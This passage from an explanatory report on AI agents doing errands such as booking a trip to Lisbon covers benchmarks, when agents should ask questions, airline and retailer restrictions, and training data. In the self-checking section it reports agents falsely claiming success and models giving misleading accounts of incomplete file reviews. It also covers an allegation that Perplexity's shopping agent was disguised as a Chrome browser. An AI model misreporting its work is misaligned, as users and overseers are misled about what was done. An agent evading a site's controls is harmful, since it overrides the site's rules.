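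Engineers can also build a checking step into the harness. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that divides a task into smaller goals, checks whether it has met each one, and revises the plan when it hasn't. The agent completed about 53% of 630 tasks on WebArena, an older set of imitation websites, compared with 46% for the best alternative. It did better on shopping and discussion-forum tasks, but not on maps or code hosting. The harness also changed how the agent planned and remembered things, so the seven-point gain can't all be attributed to the checks. The same language model did the work and the checking, and a model that has misread a date will often approve a booking for that date.

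### The same booking with a test for every requirement

Suppose a travel office gave the agent a program that tests an itinerary against the six requirements of the Lisbon trip, and let the agent run it as often as it liked before paying. For the agent that chose the three o'clock flight home, the program would report that the flight leaves two hours before the last session ends. This would handle detection and most of the diagnosis. Undoing the mistake would also be easy, because the agent wouldn't have bought anything yet and could pick a later flight.

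If the lack of such tests fully explained the gap, the agent should now book trips about as well as it completes software tasks of the same length. The closest evidence comes from TravelPlanner, the early test in which GPT-4 produced acceptable itineraries 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and that adding external programs to check and criticise the plans raised it to about 65%. That improvement is far bigger than the one Lobo and colleagues got from having a model check its own work. But about a third of the plans were still unacceptable, even though the agents only had to plan the trips, not book them on real websites.

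Writing the tests is the hard part. The program can check the flight home only if it is given the time the last session ends. Somebody must therefore read the invitation, look for a later message that changes the date, and turn "not too expensive" into a figure, which is much of the work the traveller wanted to hand over. If the agent writes the tests itself but never opened the organiser's second email, it will write them for the wrong dates, and the wrong booking will pass all six tests.

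Programmers face the same problem, as the agent that passed 225 tests shows. They can at least run the program and see what happens, while the only complete test of a trip is to take it. The thought experiment therefore supports only part of the explanation. Tests would stop an agent from paying for a flight that conflicts with information it already has, but they wouldn't help with a fact that neither the agent nor whoever wrote the tests had found.

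It would be fairly easy to measure how much tests help. The designers of errand benchmarks already have programs that check each requirement, but run them after the agent has finished. They could show one group of agents the results partway through and give another group the same number of extra attempts without them. Any difference between the groups would be the effect of the feedback.

### Do newer models check their work more?

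Many of these failures come from models released in the first half of 2026 or earlier, and some evidence suggests that newer ones may be better at checking their work. In the study by Hu and colleagues, models that completed more tasks also noticed more of their mistakes. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control a robot by writing code. The one running on Astra wrongly claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, compared with 27% and 34% for two agents running on Claude Opus. Moving objects with a robot is quite different from booking a trip, but both require the agent to judge for itself whether it has finished.

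The file reviews suggest the opposite. Smyth and colleagues included several models from the summer of 2026, and these often gave misleading reports too.

| Model | Looked at every file | Misleading reports among incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |

Fable 5 was the most thorough of the 12 models, but it was more likely than Opus 5 to mislead the user when it had skipped something. Greater ability evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate report. The leading models of December may do better, but none of these studies covers them.

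Models have also improved much more slowly at noticing mistakes than at avoiding them. The weakest model that Hu and colleagues tested completed 5% of tasks from a fresh start and noticed a problem in 20% of its attempts to recover. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks and noticed a problem in 38% of its attempts. This may be partly because a better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, and the ones it still makes are harder to spot. That would hold down the rate at which it notices problems even if it had become more careful.

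## Unstated preferences and when to ask

An agent can avoid every mistake described so far and still book a trip the traveller dislikes, because a request like the one for Lisbon leaves out most of what the traveller cares about. These omissions explain some failures, and some people think they are the main reason agents struggle with errands, but agents also fail many travel tests in which the request spells out what the traveller wants.

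### Where a traveller's wishes are

A traveller states some preferences in the request, and an agent can infer others from records such as old bookings. The rest don't exist yet, because people often find out what they want only when they see the options. The last two kinds are both tacit preferences, meaning the user hasn't stated them.

| Kind of wish | Example from the Lisbon trip | How the agent can find out |
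|---|---|---|
| Stated constraint | The trip is to Lisbon, for a two-day meeting | Read the request |
| Preference that records reveal | The traveller chose an aisle seat on each of the last nine flights | Search old bookings |
| Preference formed on seeing the options | The traveller would pay €60 more to avoid leaving home at four in the morning | Show both flights with their prices |

"Not too expensive" belongs in all three rows. The traveller said it, earlier trips suggest a price limit, and the traveller may well abandon that limit after learning that the cheap hotel is 50 minutes from the venue.

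Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent travellers and nine professional travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. One traveller knew roughly what sort of hotel she wanted but couldn't put it into keywords, so she preferred to browse until she recognised it. A mother filtered for child-friendly restaurants, then rejected one after reading that it was the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to. The travel agents send new clients a form, but clients often ignore it or leave it incomplete.

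People also leave details out of requests unrelated to travel. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the scientific literature. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final question contained information missing from the first. The missing detail was most often a limit such as a period or place (45%), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

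The study covers only reworded questions, so it doesn't show how often people leave something out. The logs also can't show whether the researchers forgot to mention a detail or realised they wanted it only when they saw the answer.

### Twenty-five small choices

Suppose a trip involves 25 small choices that depend on taste, such as the seat, the departure time, the type of room and whether to add breakfast. If an agent makes the traveller's preferred choice 95% of the time, and the choices are independent, it gets all 25 right on only 28% of trips (0.95^25) and gets an average of 1.25 wrong per trip.

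Most of these misses may not matter. Many travellers who prefer an aisle seat will sit by the window for a few hours without complaint. If only five of the 25 choices matter, the agent gets them all right on 77% of trips. If only three matter, it does so on 86%. The misses will probably also cluster on the same trips, as agents' other mistakes do. An agent that misjudges how thrifty the traveller is may get the flight, the hotel and the taxi all wrong.

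The objection is mostly right. The 28% is the chance of booking exactly the trip the traveller would have booked, and few travellers need that. But even if only five choices matter, the agent would get at least one of them wrong on nearly a quarter of trips. If it could tell which five mattered, it could do much better by asking about those and deciding the other 20 itself.

### When a question is worth asking

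An agent should ask when the expected loss that the answer would prevent is greater than the burden of the interruption. If the answer would settle the matter, that expected loss is q × L, where q is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong and L is the loss to the traveller if it is.

The figures below are invented, and they assume that an interruption costs the traveller €3 worth of time and attention.

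| Choice | Chance that the guess is wrong | Loss if it is | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle or window seat | 30% | €5 | €1.50 | No |
| Fly the evening before or the same morning | 30% | €100 | €30 | Yes |
| Whether the meeting dates in the calendar still hold | 1% | €500 | €5 | Yes |

Even if the agent is fairly sure of the dates, it should ask about them, because a mistake would be so expensive. Putting several questions in one message interrupts the user only once, so an agent that has to ask about the flight may as well ask about the seat too. It should ask before it pays, since until then a wrong guess wastes only some planning.

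Asking "How early are you willing to fly?" may not help much if the traveller has never thought about it. The agent will usually get a useful answer by offering two real flights, such as one at 6:10 and one at 9:40 for €60 more. This is a reason to show the traveller a plan at step 17 of the Lisbon trip, even when the agent has no particular question.

The rule is hard to follow because the agent has to estimate both q and L. In Princeton's reliability tests, agents were poor at telling which of their answers were wrong. Agents also have no reason to ask about a restriction they don't suspect.

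*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm such gaps do, using versions of 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, that share fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

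Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the same system's average result when given full instructions. By this estimate, asking would allow some of the unfinished work to be completed but would leave most of the constraint violations in place. An agent without a clear goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know the employer bans a certain airline will simply book the flight. It's harsh to mark an agent down for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing, but the employer may still refuse to pay for the ticket.

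### Agents tend to guess

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents guess instead of asking its simulated user. In one task, the agent applies for a DS-2019, a form that exchange visitors to the United States need. Some evidence about the applicant's finances is missing, and the weaker agents submitted the application without it.

This evidence is thin because only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent will ask. On those six, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, compared with about 49% for each across the whole test. Tasks that called for a question were not consistently harder than the rest. The scores also cover everything else in the task, so they are a weak measure of whether an agent asks when it should.

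Wen and colleagues found the same habit in research agents. The researchers removed details from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. When even one detail was missing, the answers fit the original question less well, although their citations were about as accurate as before. The agents often didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. They filled the gaps with whatever their training made seem likely. An agent that booked travel this way would arrange a competent trip, but one suited to a typical business traveller rather than to the user.

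Developers are trying to change this. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks "when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential ones. This is close to the rule above, and continuing to work also makes questions less disruptive. OpenAI's launch post gives no figures for how often Astra correctly judges when to ask, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of Astra's behavior.

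Training can make agents ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to weigh the value of a question, then tested it on both vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases. But recognising a vague instruction is easier than deciding whether the missing detail is worth an interruption. For example, "Book me a seat" is vague, but most travellers would still rather not be asked about it.

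A harness can also include a way for the agent to ask questions. In the travel half of the *Human Tool* study (2026), the agent could consult the 16 human participants at critical decisions, much as it would call a search tool.

### What the travel tests found

In TravelPlanner, a 2024 test, an agent searched six travel databases and wrote one multi-day plan. According to *TREK* (2026), a newer travel test, the plan had to satisfy both the request and common sense. GPT-4 produced acceptable plans 0.6% of the time.

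Pass rates on TravelPlanner have risen far above the early 0.6%. *AutoRefine* (2026), a system that turns records of earlier runs into reusable skills, passed 145 of 180 cases (81%). Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroupTravelBench*, cite pass rates above 97% for methods that use formal tools to search for a plan that meets every constraint, and they consider the test largely solved. TravelPlanner never tested unstated preferences, so neither the early failures nor the later successes show how well agents handle them.

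Four newer tests differ in how much the agent knows about the traveller's wishes.

| Test | What the agent knows | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPlanning, January 2026 | Every wish, from the request | 35% of plans fully correct |
| TravelEval, June 2026 | Every wish, from the request | Budget met in 38% of plans without tools, 57% with them |
| Trip+, June 2026 | A profile of the traveller, plus the conversation | 0.90 for explicit constraints, 0.52 from simulated travellers |
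| GroupTravelBench, May 2026 | One to three wishes per person, and the rest only by asking | 64% of preferences found, 12% of plans valid |

*DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 travel tasks in Chinese and English. Each request states all the user's preferences, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine or a flight after seven in the morning. The researchers also planted obstacles in the database, such as an attraction closed on the obvious day. The agent must produce a timetable accurate to the minute, with all the costs.

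The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 85.8% on a score that combines personal wishes with common sense, but only 35.0% of its plans were correct in every respect. It met all the personal wishes in 83.3% of tasks. So in about 48% of tasks (83.3 − 35.0), its plan met every wish but failed on something that better knowledge of the traveller's tastes would not have fixed, such as opening hours, travel times or arithmetic.

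Models also have trouble with explicit preferences, such as a budget. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,150 requests for trips in China. GPT-4o kept to the budget in 38% of its plans and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%, while a simple program written to put the budget first did so in 92%. These models had to plan without tools, and an agent that could use them kept to the budget in 57% of its plans. When requests included more preferences, every model matched a smaller share of them.

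### A traveller made of four language models

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations about trips in China. Over several turns, the traveller changes the budget, adds a companion or runs into bad weather. Each time, the agent must revise the plan, ask a question or explain that the request is impossible. It can see a profile of the traveller with details such as budget, mobility and preferred pace. Four language models then go through the finished timetable as that traveller would and rate each activity on factors such as tiredness, time pressure and comfort.

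Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on explicit constraints, the highest of any model, but only 0.64 on preferences implied by the profile. The simulated travellers gave their highest score, 0.52, to GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents produce workable trips that would exhaust the people taking them.

There is some reason to doubt the 0.52 score, however. All 18 models scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on this measure, even though their scores for explicit constraints ranged from 0.46 to 0.90. A measure that barely separates a leading model from a small one may reflect the strictness of the judges more than the quality of the trips. An analysis found traveller fatigue in 97% of Gemini's valid plans, but real holidays are often tiring too. People checked a sample of the judges' reasons, but nobody tested the plans on real trips.

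The rule-based scores are firmer evidence. Gemini had a profile of the traveller's needs but failed to act on them, scoring only 0.39 on comfort and pace. It also had trouble with ambiguous requests, choosing the right kind of response only 77% of the time. Even after the traveller clarified the request, it scored only 0.72 for carrying it out.

In GroupTravelBench, agents have to discover most of the travelers' preferences themselves. In each of its 650 tasks, an agent plans a trip in a group chat with simulated family members, friends or colleagues. On average, 4.2 of them have preferences. Each person starts by mentioning one to three wishes and may reveal the rest only if the agent asks or a plan violates something they feel strongly about. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 64% of the preferences, while none of the other eight models found more than 31%.

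Real friends are usually more forthcoming, so these figures probably understate what an agent would learn in an ordinary group chat. But they show that models differ greatly in how well they get people to share their preferences. DeepSeek did well at asking questions, but only 8% of its plans passed all the checks on transport, lodging, timing and cost, compared with 12% for Qwen3.5-Plus, which had found 30% of the preferences.

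### Are tacit preferences the core difficulty?

Agents still fail when the request states every wish, as the results from DeepPlanning and TravelEval show. They also fail on errands where taste plays no part. Zapier's office errands have one correct outcome, and the best agents fail at least two-fifths of them. Unstated preferences can't explain those failures, or most of the failures on *OSWorld 2.0*, where only six tasks require the agent to ask a question.

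Benchmarks can't show that tacit preferences are unimportant, because their designers mostly leave them out. A program can mark a booking only if there is a right answer, and a simulated traveller has only the preferences that somebody wrote down for it. A real traveller may discover that they care about noise only when comparing two hotels. On real trips, agents can therefore misjudge tastes in addition to making the errors that benchmarks measure. Suppose an agent books 58% of trips correctly, as the best one did on the travel tasks in November, and independently gets all five choices that matter right on 77% of trips. Only about 45% of its trips would then satisfy the traveller.

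Unstated preferences will probably account for a growing share of failures. The travel tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models are very likely better at handling opening hours and arithmetic. But an agent can get better at planning and still not know that a particular traveller hates early flights.

Sun and colleagues provide some of the little evidence from real people. Their eight travellers tried planning a trip with Google's Gemini and with Tripadvisor's planning tool. Both tools tended to produce an itinerary before they had much information about the traveller. One man mentioned a general interest in museums and got four museum visits in three days. Another found a famous zoo through an ordinary search and noticed that Gemini had left it out. If he had relied on Gemini alone, he would not have had the chance to decide whether to go.

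The sessions lasted about half an hour per tool and took place in the summer of 2024, so they don't show how current agents behave. The findings about people are less likely to go out of date, because someone who discovers what they want by looking around will still need to do that, however good the agent is.

### What an assistant learns over months

A newly hired human assistant doesn't know the traveller's tastes either, but learns them by booking a few slightly wrong trips and hearing about the mistakes. After some months, the assistant seldom needs to ask. An agent starts every task without that experience unless its harness saves something from earlier tasks, so memory seems like a possible remedy.

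Professional travel agents have ways to learn a client's preferences quickly. One told Sun and colleagues that she asks new clients about their most memorable trips. When a couple described a meal in Paris, she concluded that their next plan should put food first. When a client says only that they want to go hiking, another agent asks whether they mean a paved path or a dirt trail through the mountains. A language model could easily ask the same questions, and its harness could save the answers.

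An agent could also learn from what the traveller has done before. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,400 planning tasks, each with a record of about 40 clicks, saved favourites and bookings. The agent must infer the traveller's preferences from the record and plan a trip to match. GPT-4.1, now an old model, met every requirement in 0.5% of the hardest tasks. A much smaller model did better after the researchers trained it on such tasks and gave it a memory for storing preferences as it worked.

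Agents can therefore learn to use records better, but the records in this test are tidier than real ones. A language model generated them by playing travellers with known tastes, under rules that allowed misleading clicks but required every booking to match the traveller's preferences. Real people sometimes book a hotel because it was the last one left or because their employer chose it. The 0.5% also reflects plans that failed for reasons unrelated to taste, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4.1 inferred the travellers' preferences.

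Even an accurate record of past trips can fail to show what a traveller wants next. Two of the travellers Sun and colleagues interviewed were each planning to return to a city they had visited before. One wanted to see the old places again, and the other wanted to avoid them. An agent that knew only where they had been could not have known which traveller wanted which, but it could have found out by asking each of them one question.

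An agent may also remember a preference and still not use it. In Trip+, the profile served as the agent's memory, but the plans were still too crowded. Gemini also lost track of wishes within a single conversation. In the longest scenarios, its score for carrying out the current request fell to 0.41 when that request was ambiguous and followed earlier changes.

An agent may benefit more easily from remembering how to do a task than from remembering a person's tastes. Without the skills it had built from earlier runs, AutoRefine's pass rate on TravelPlanner fell from 81% to 61%. Those skills help with any traveller's trip, while a note that one person dislikes early flights helps only that person. None of these studies followed an agent and a real traveller for months, so nobody has measured how closely an agent with memory would match a human assistant's gradual improvement.

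Memory changes which questions are worth asking. Asking about the aisle seat would save the traveller an expected €1.50 on one trip but take €3 worth of attention, so an agent that will forget the answer shouldn't ask. If the agent remembers the answer for the next ten trips, asking once saves an expected €15. An agent with a good memory should therefore ask more questions than seems reasonable in its first few weeks, and far fewer after that.

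## Websites, payments and permissions that stop a capable agent

An agent that knows what the traveller wants and makes no mistakes can still fail to book the trip, because airlines, hotels and banks control whether software may use their services. A failed booking on a real website is therefore weak evidence about the model. But agents also fail on imitation websites, whose designers leave out most of these obstacles, so the obstacles can't explain those failures.

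### Where the Lisbon trip gets stuck

One way to tell whether the website or the agent is responsible for a failure is to imagine a careful human assistant with the same request, password and card. If the website would have let the assistant through but blocked the agent only because it is software, the website is responsible. Picking the wrong date is the agent's failure if the assistant would have picked the right one.

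| Obstacle | Where it affects the Lisbon trip | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bot blocking | Searching for flights and hotels (steps 9 to 15) | The site shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or doesn't load |
| No program interface | The same searches | The agent has to click through pages designed for people |
| Login | Using details saved in an airline account (steps 8 and 19) | The airline sends a code to the traveller's phone |
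| Changing fares and seats | Between finding a flight and paying for it (steps 11 to 19) | The price rises or the last seat sells |
| Payment authentication | Paying for the flights and hotel (steps 19 and 21) | The bank asks the cardholder to approve the payment |
| Terms of service | Any time after the airline issues the ticket (step 20) | The airline cancels the booking |
| Unclear liability | After a wrong purchase | The traveller, the airline, the bank and the agent's maker may disagree about who pays |

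Several of these obstacles would also delay a human assistant, who would have to call the traveller for a code sent to their phone, or look for another flight if the first one sold out. An agent can therefore still be judged partly on how it responds to them. If the bank needs the traveller's approval, a good agent tells the traveller, waits, and then finishes the booking, rather than clicking the same button repeatedly.

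Fares can also change while the agent waits for the traveller to answer a question. Suppose the agent finds a flight for €180 at noon and asks the traveller to approve it, and the traveller agrees at six, when the fare is €240. The approved fare is no longer available, so the agent has to ask again. It could avoid this by asking at noon for a price limit as well as approval.

### Bain's attempts to book a flight

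The consultancy Bain tried to book travel with several major European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. It used agents that operate a browser, the travel agencies' own plug-ins, and airline links generated from prompts. To succeed, a tool only had to reach the payment page. None did so reliably, although attempts through the travel agencies went better.

Browser agents regularly got stuck on ordinary parts of a page, such as the date picker or the fare selector. They kept trying for 10 to 20 minutes without making progress, then gave up and sent the user to a travel agency or a price-comparison site. CAPTCHAs, two-factor authentication, identity checks, optional extras and session time-outs also frequently interrupted attempts.

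Bain attributes the results to airlines having designed these sites for people and protected them against older kinds of intrusion. That explains the trouble with CAPTCHAs and identity checks, but it is less convincing for date pickers. Most people can use a date picker, and airlines don't use them to keep software out, so an agent that loops on one for 20 minutes is at least partly at fault. Both the airline and the agent contribute to time-outs, since the airline sets the limit but a faster agent would finish within it.

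The test is closer to a demonstration than a measurement, because Bain doesn't give the number of attempts and readers can't calculate a success rate. The write-up also has no date, so the agents may be well behind those of December 2026. Bain may also have a commercial interest in its conclusion that airlines should urgently adapt their systems for agents, since consultancies sell that kind of project. Its account of where attempts failed is still useful because it shows that website obstacles and agent mistakes can occur in the same booking.

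### United's ban

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines said it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The ban is in the airline's contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new clause, which prohibits "the use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else.

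The definition of an agent includes AI-enabled browsers and applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". If the best flight to Lisbon were on United, the agent's booking would be unacceptable even if the traveller reviewed the plan and approved the payment. The definition also covers software that searches for flights, and Schlappig warns that the wording could affect tools that find seats travellers can buy with miles.

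*AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United also reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the rule. An agent could therefore pay for the right flight, confirm that United had issued the ticket and truthfully report success, but the traveller could still lose the seat later.

United gives two main reasons for banning third-party AI agents from booking. In its announcement, quoted in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Menon, 2026), the airline warns that sharing a login with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of miles. It also argues that an agent could break federal rules at check-in, when passengers must declare that their bags contain nothing prohibited.

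The concern about unintended purchases is reasonable. Even on imitation websites, the best agent in November failed 11 of 26 travel tasks, and agents often report success when they have failed. Sharing a password is also risky, however well the agent works. But these reasons don't fully explain such a broad ban. An agent in a browser where the traveller has already logged in may not need the password, and a traveller who checks the dates before approving the payment would catch many of the mistakes United describes, although an airline can't easily tell whether anyone checked. The rule about bags is a good reason to stop agents from checking passengers in, but not from booking.

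United also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), which reproduces part of the CBS report, quotes the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt, who thinks United doesn't want another powerful intermediary on top of Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. He adds that flight searches cost airlines money and that AI agents make a great many of them. Menon reports that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines are partly worried that AI companies could eventually want payment for bookings.

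A second test by Bain gives airlines some grounds for this worry. Bain sent three leading language models 60 flight requests that named no airline, on routes important to three large European carriers. The models went directly to airlines' websites only about 5% of the time. They often sent users to an online travel agency even when their first choice was one of the carriers. Bain attributes this to the agencies' cleaner, better-structured data. An airline that blocks agents from its own site may therefore still lose direct customers to intermediaries, which is probably why United is also restricting access through travel agencies and aggregators.

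Cross reports that Delta has no arrangement that lets outside agents such as ChatGPT book on its platforms, but its own assistant, Delta Concierge, makes and changes bookings for logged-in customers. Delta evidently accepts that AI can handle bookings, though it can test its own assistant much more thoroughly than an outside one. Southwest built a plug-in that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights, then sends them to its own website to buy, which gives the airline a new source of customers. OpenAI is reportedly discussing AI booking features with Expedia and Booking.com, but no named source has confirmed the details.

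The same agent might therefore book one airline's flight to Lisbon but not another's, solely because the second airline's policy doesn't permit it to. A traveller comparing the two results could easily conclude that the agent was unreliable.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In the leading American court case on the subject, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its browser, Comet. Comet has an assistant that can browse and buy things through a user's own Amazon account. Amazon argued that the assistant violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

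Amazon complained that Perplexity's shopping assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon alleges that Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, then resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. If that is true, Amazon couldn't easily have applied different rules to people and agents.

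On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The court thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, holding that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool.

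Here too, Amazon's stated concerns overlap with its business interests. eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists Amazon's complaints that Perplexity's Comet browser created privacy risks and made shopping worse. Amazon also said it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers. Advertisers pay to reach people, so Amazon could lose revenue if agents did much of the browsing. Perplexity, which benefits if Comet can shop anywhere, replied that Amazon had suffered no real harm.

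The appeals court sided with Perplexity on this as well, saying a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit isn't over, because the appeals court sent it back to the district court.

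The ruling may not help a traveller much. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided only on the facts before it, so a differently designed agent might get a different result. The decision also concerned computer-fraud laws, while United relies on a contract, so United could still try to cancel a ticket even if the agent that booked it broke no fraud law. The court lifted an order against Perplexity, but it didn't require Amazon to make its website usable by agents.

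A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) drafted in June would set rules for how AI agents use large online platforms on a person's behalf. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could authorise independent bodies to certify agents and could set terms of access for particular kinds of business. If a platform had its own agent, the commission could require it to give other companies' agents equivalent access. That would challenge an arrangement like Delta's if the law treated airlines as large platforms.

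### Who pays for the wrong ticket

Suppose the agent buys a €400 non-refundable ticket to Lisbon for the wrong week. The airline sold the ticket the agent ordered, and the bank charged the right card. The traveller didn't want that flight but had given the agent the card. This is harder to resolve than a stolen-card case, in which the buyer had no permission to buy anything.

A traveller who gives an agent their banking login shouldn't assume that the bank will treat the agent's mistakes as fraud. Under U.S. Bank's *Digital Services Agreement*, the bank presumes that the customer authorised any activity under their login or on their device unless they tell the bank otherwise. The bank also says that it isn't responsible for managing what third parties may do with a customer's login, and the agreement now has a section on AI agents. These terms cover the bank's digital services and don't settle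 every dispute over a card payment to an airline.

The traveller can avoid some of this risk by letting the agent prepare the booking and then making the payment themselves. They can then also approve the bank's request, and they may notice if the agent has chosen the wrong week. But they have to be available before the fare changes or the session expires, and using the agent this way would still break United's rule.

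### What live tests and imitation sites can show

An agent's success rate on live websites depends on how often the websites let it through and how often it then completes the task correctly. If an agent books the right flight in 40 of 100 attempts, the websites may have let it through 80 times and it made a mistake in 40 of those attempts. Or they may have let it through only 50 times and it made a mistake in 10. The success rate alone can't show whether the agent or the websites need more work.

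An imitation website without these obstacles measures how often the agent and its harness succeed when nothing blocks them. On November's travel tasks, the best agent's rate was about 58%. If real websites hypothetically blocked a quarter of attempts, the same agent would succeed about 43% of the time (0.75 × 0.58). Removing every block would raise that to 58%, and perfecting the agent while leaving the blocks in place would raise it to 75%.

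This calculation assumes that the agent does equally well on real and imitation sites once it gets in. It may do worse on real sites, which are slower, change their layout and run out of seats. Its chances of getting in and of completing the task may also be related, since an airline with complicated pages may have strict security too.

Imitation sites are better than real ones for comparing models and finding their mistakes, because every agent sees the same flights and can complete the purchase without spending money. Failures on these sites also show that agents wouldn't book reliably even if websites let them in. But a high score wouldn't show that an agent could book a real trip, because the test might not have included a CAPTCHA or a bank's approval screen.

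A live test shows what a customer would experience on particular websites at a particular time. It is a poor way to compare models unless they run at the same time and from similar connections, because a site may block one model and not another. The results can also go out of date quickly. An agent that could book United flights on November 10 no longer had permission to do so two days later, though it was no less capable.

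Testers could better separate the causes by having a person attempt each booking twice, once in an ordinary browser and once using the agent's browser and network connection. If the person succeeded only in the ordinary browser, the site would probably be blocking the agent's browser or connection. If the person succeeded both times but the agent failed, the agent would be the more likely cause, though some sites also look for unusual mouse movements or typing and might block the agent for those.

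Designers of imitation sites could also put some of the obstacles back. An imitation airline could send a login code to a simulated traveller, raise the fare before payment or refuse automated bookings. The test could check whether the agent asked for the code, stayed within the price limit and respected the refusal. Even when an airline doesn't allow an agent to book, the agent can promptly tell the traveller so.

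## Whether training on specialised data closes the gap

Agents may also fail at errands because developers have given them far more practice at programming. On this view, booking a trip isn't especially hard for a language model, and suitable training data would close most of the gap. Several 2026 studies tested parts of this idea and found that a few thousand examples of office work can greatly improve a small model, but they don't show that the improvement would carry over to an office with unfamiliar software.

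### The argument and its premises

The data explanation has four premises:

1. Models improve most at work for which developers have many examples and an automatic way to mark the results.
2. Programming and mathematics have both.
3. Errands leave few public records and are expensive to simulate.
4. AI companies valued programming and mathematics more highly, so they worked on those first.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model marks its attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that this worked best on tasks with clear right answers. When OpenAI used it to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, performance improved most in those areas. But skills can carry over to tasks outside the training. A later model, o3, could work out where a photograph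 was taken, though nobody had explicitly trained it to do that.

Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter around the start of 2026, collected the views of 18 people at AI labs and at companies that make training material. One researcher told them that code and maths were the "most plentiful" kinds. A maths problem needs only a question and an answer, and a programming task can start from an existing project with a failing test. Errands can also be checked automatically, since a program can look in a database for the right booking, but programmers had already written millions of tests for their own purposes, while hardly anyone writes a test for a business trip.

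The first half of the third premise also holds up fairly well. Cheng and colleagues found data on real group travel planning hard to collect because the planning happens in private chats, so they had a language model generate the travellers' preferences. For *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) had a collection of real office work, but it yielded too few complete tasks to train a model on. The second half, that simulating errands is too expensive, is more doubtful.

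The fourth premise, that labs choose tasks for prestige, is mostly conjecture. Labs did start with maths and code, but that may be because those tasks were easy to mark or because programmers pay for AI tools. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs look for work that is "valuable" and "quantifiable", and expected office workflows to "explode" for that reason. Another interviewee thought the demand for maths tasks might be shrinking. Neither remark suggests that prestige drives the choice. The data explanation doesn't depend on this premise, because models would have had less practice at errands whatever the labs' reasons.

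### How a model practises office work

A training environment has four parts. *AssetForge* (Liu, Tang and Chen, 2026) gives a complete example, in which an agent does the billing for a fictional studio. The table compares it with a possible environment for the Lisbon trip.

| Part | Billing task | Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of applications | Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets | An inbox, a calendar, an airline site and a hotel site |
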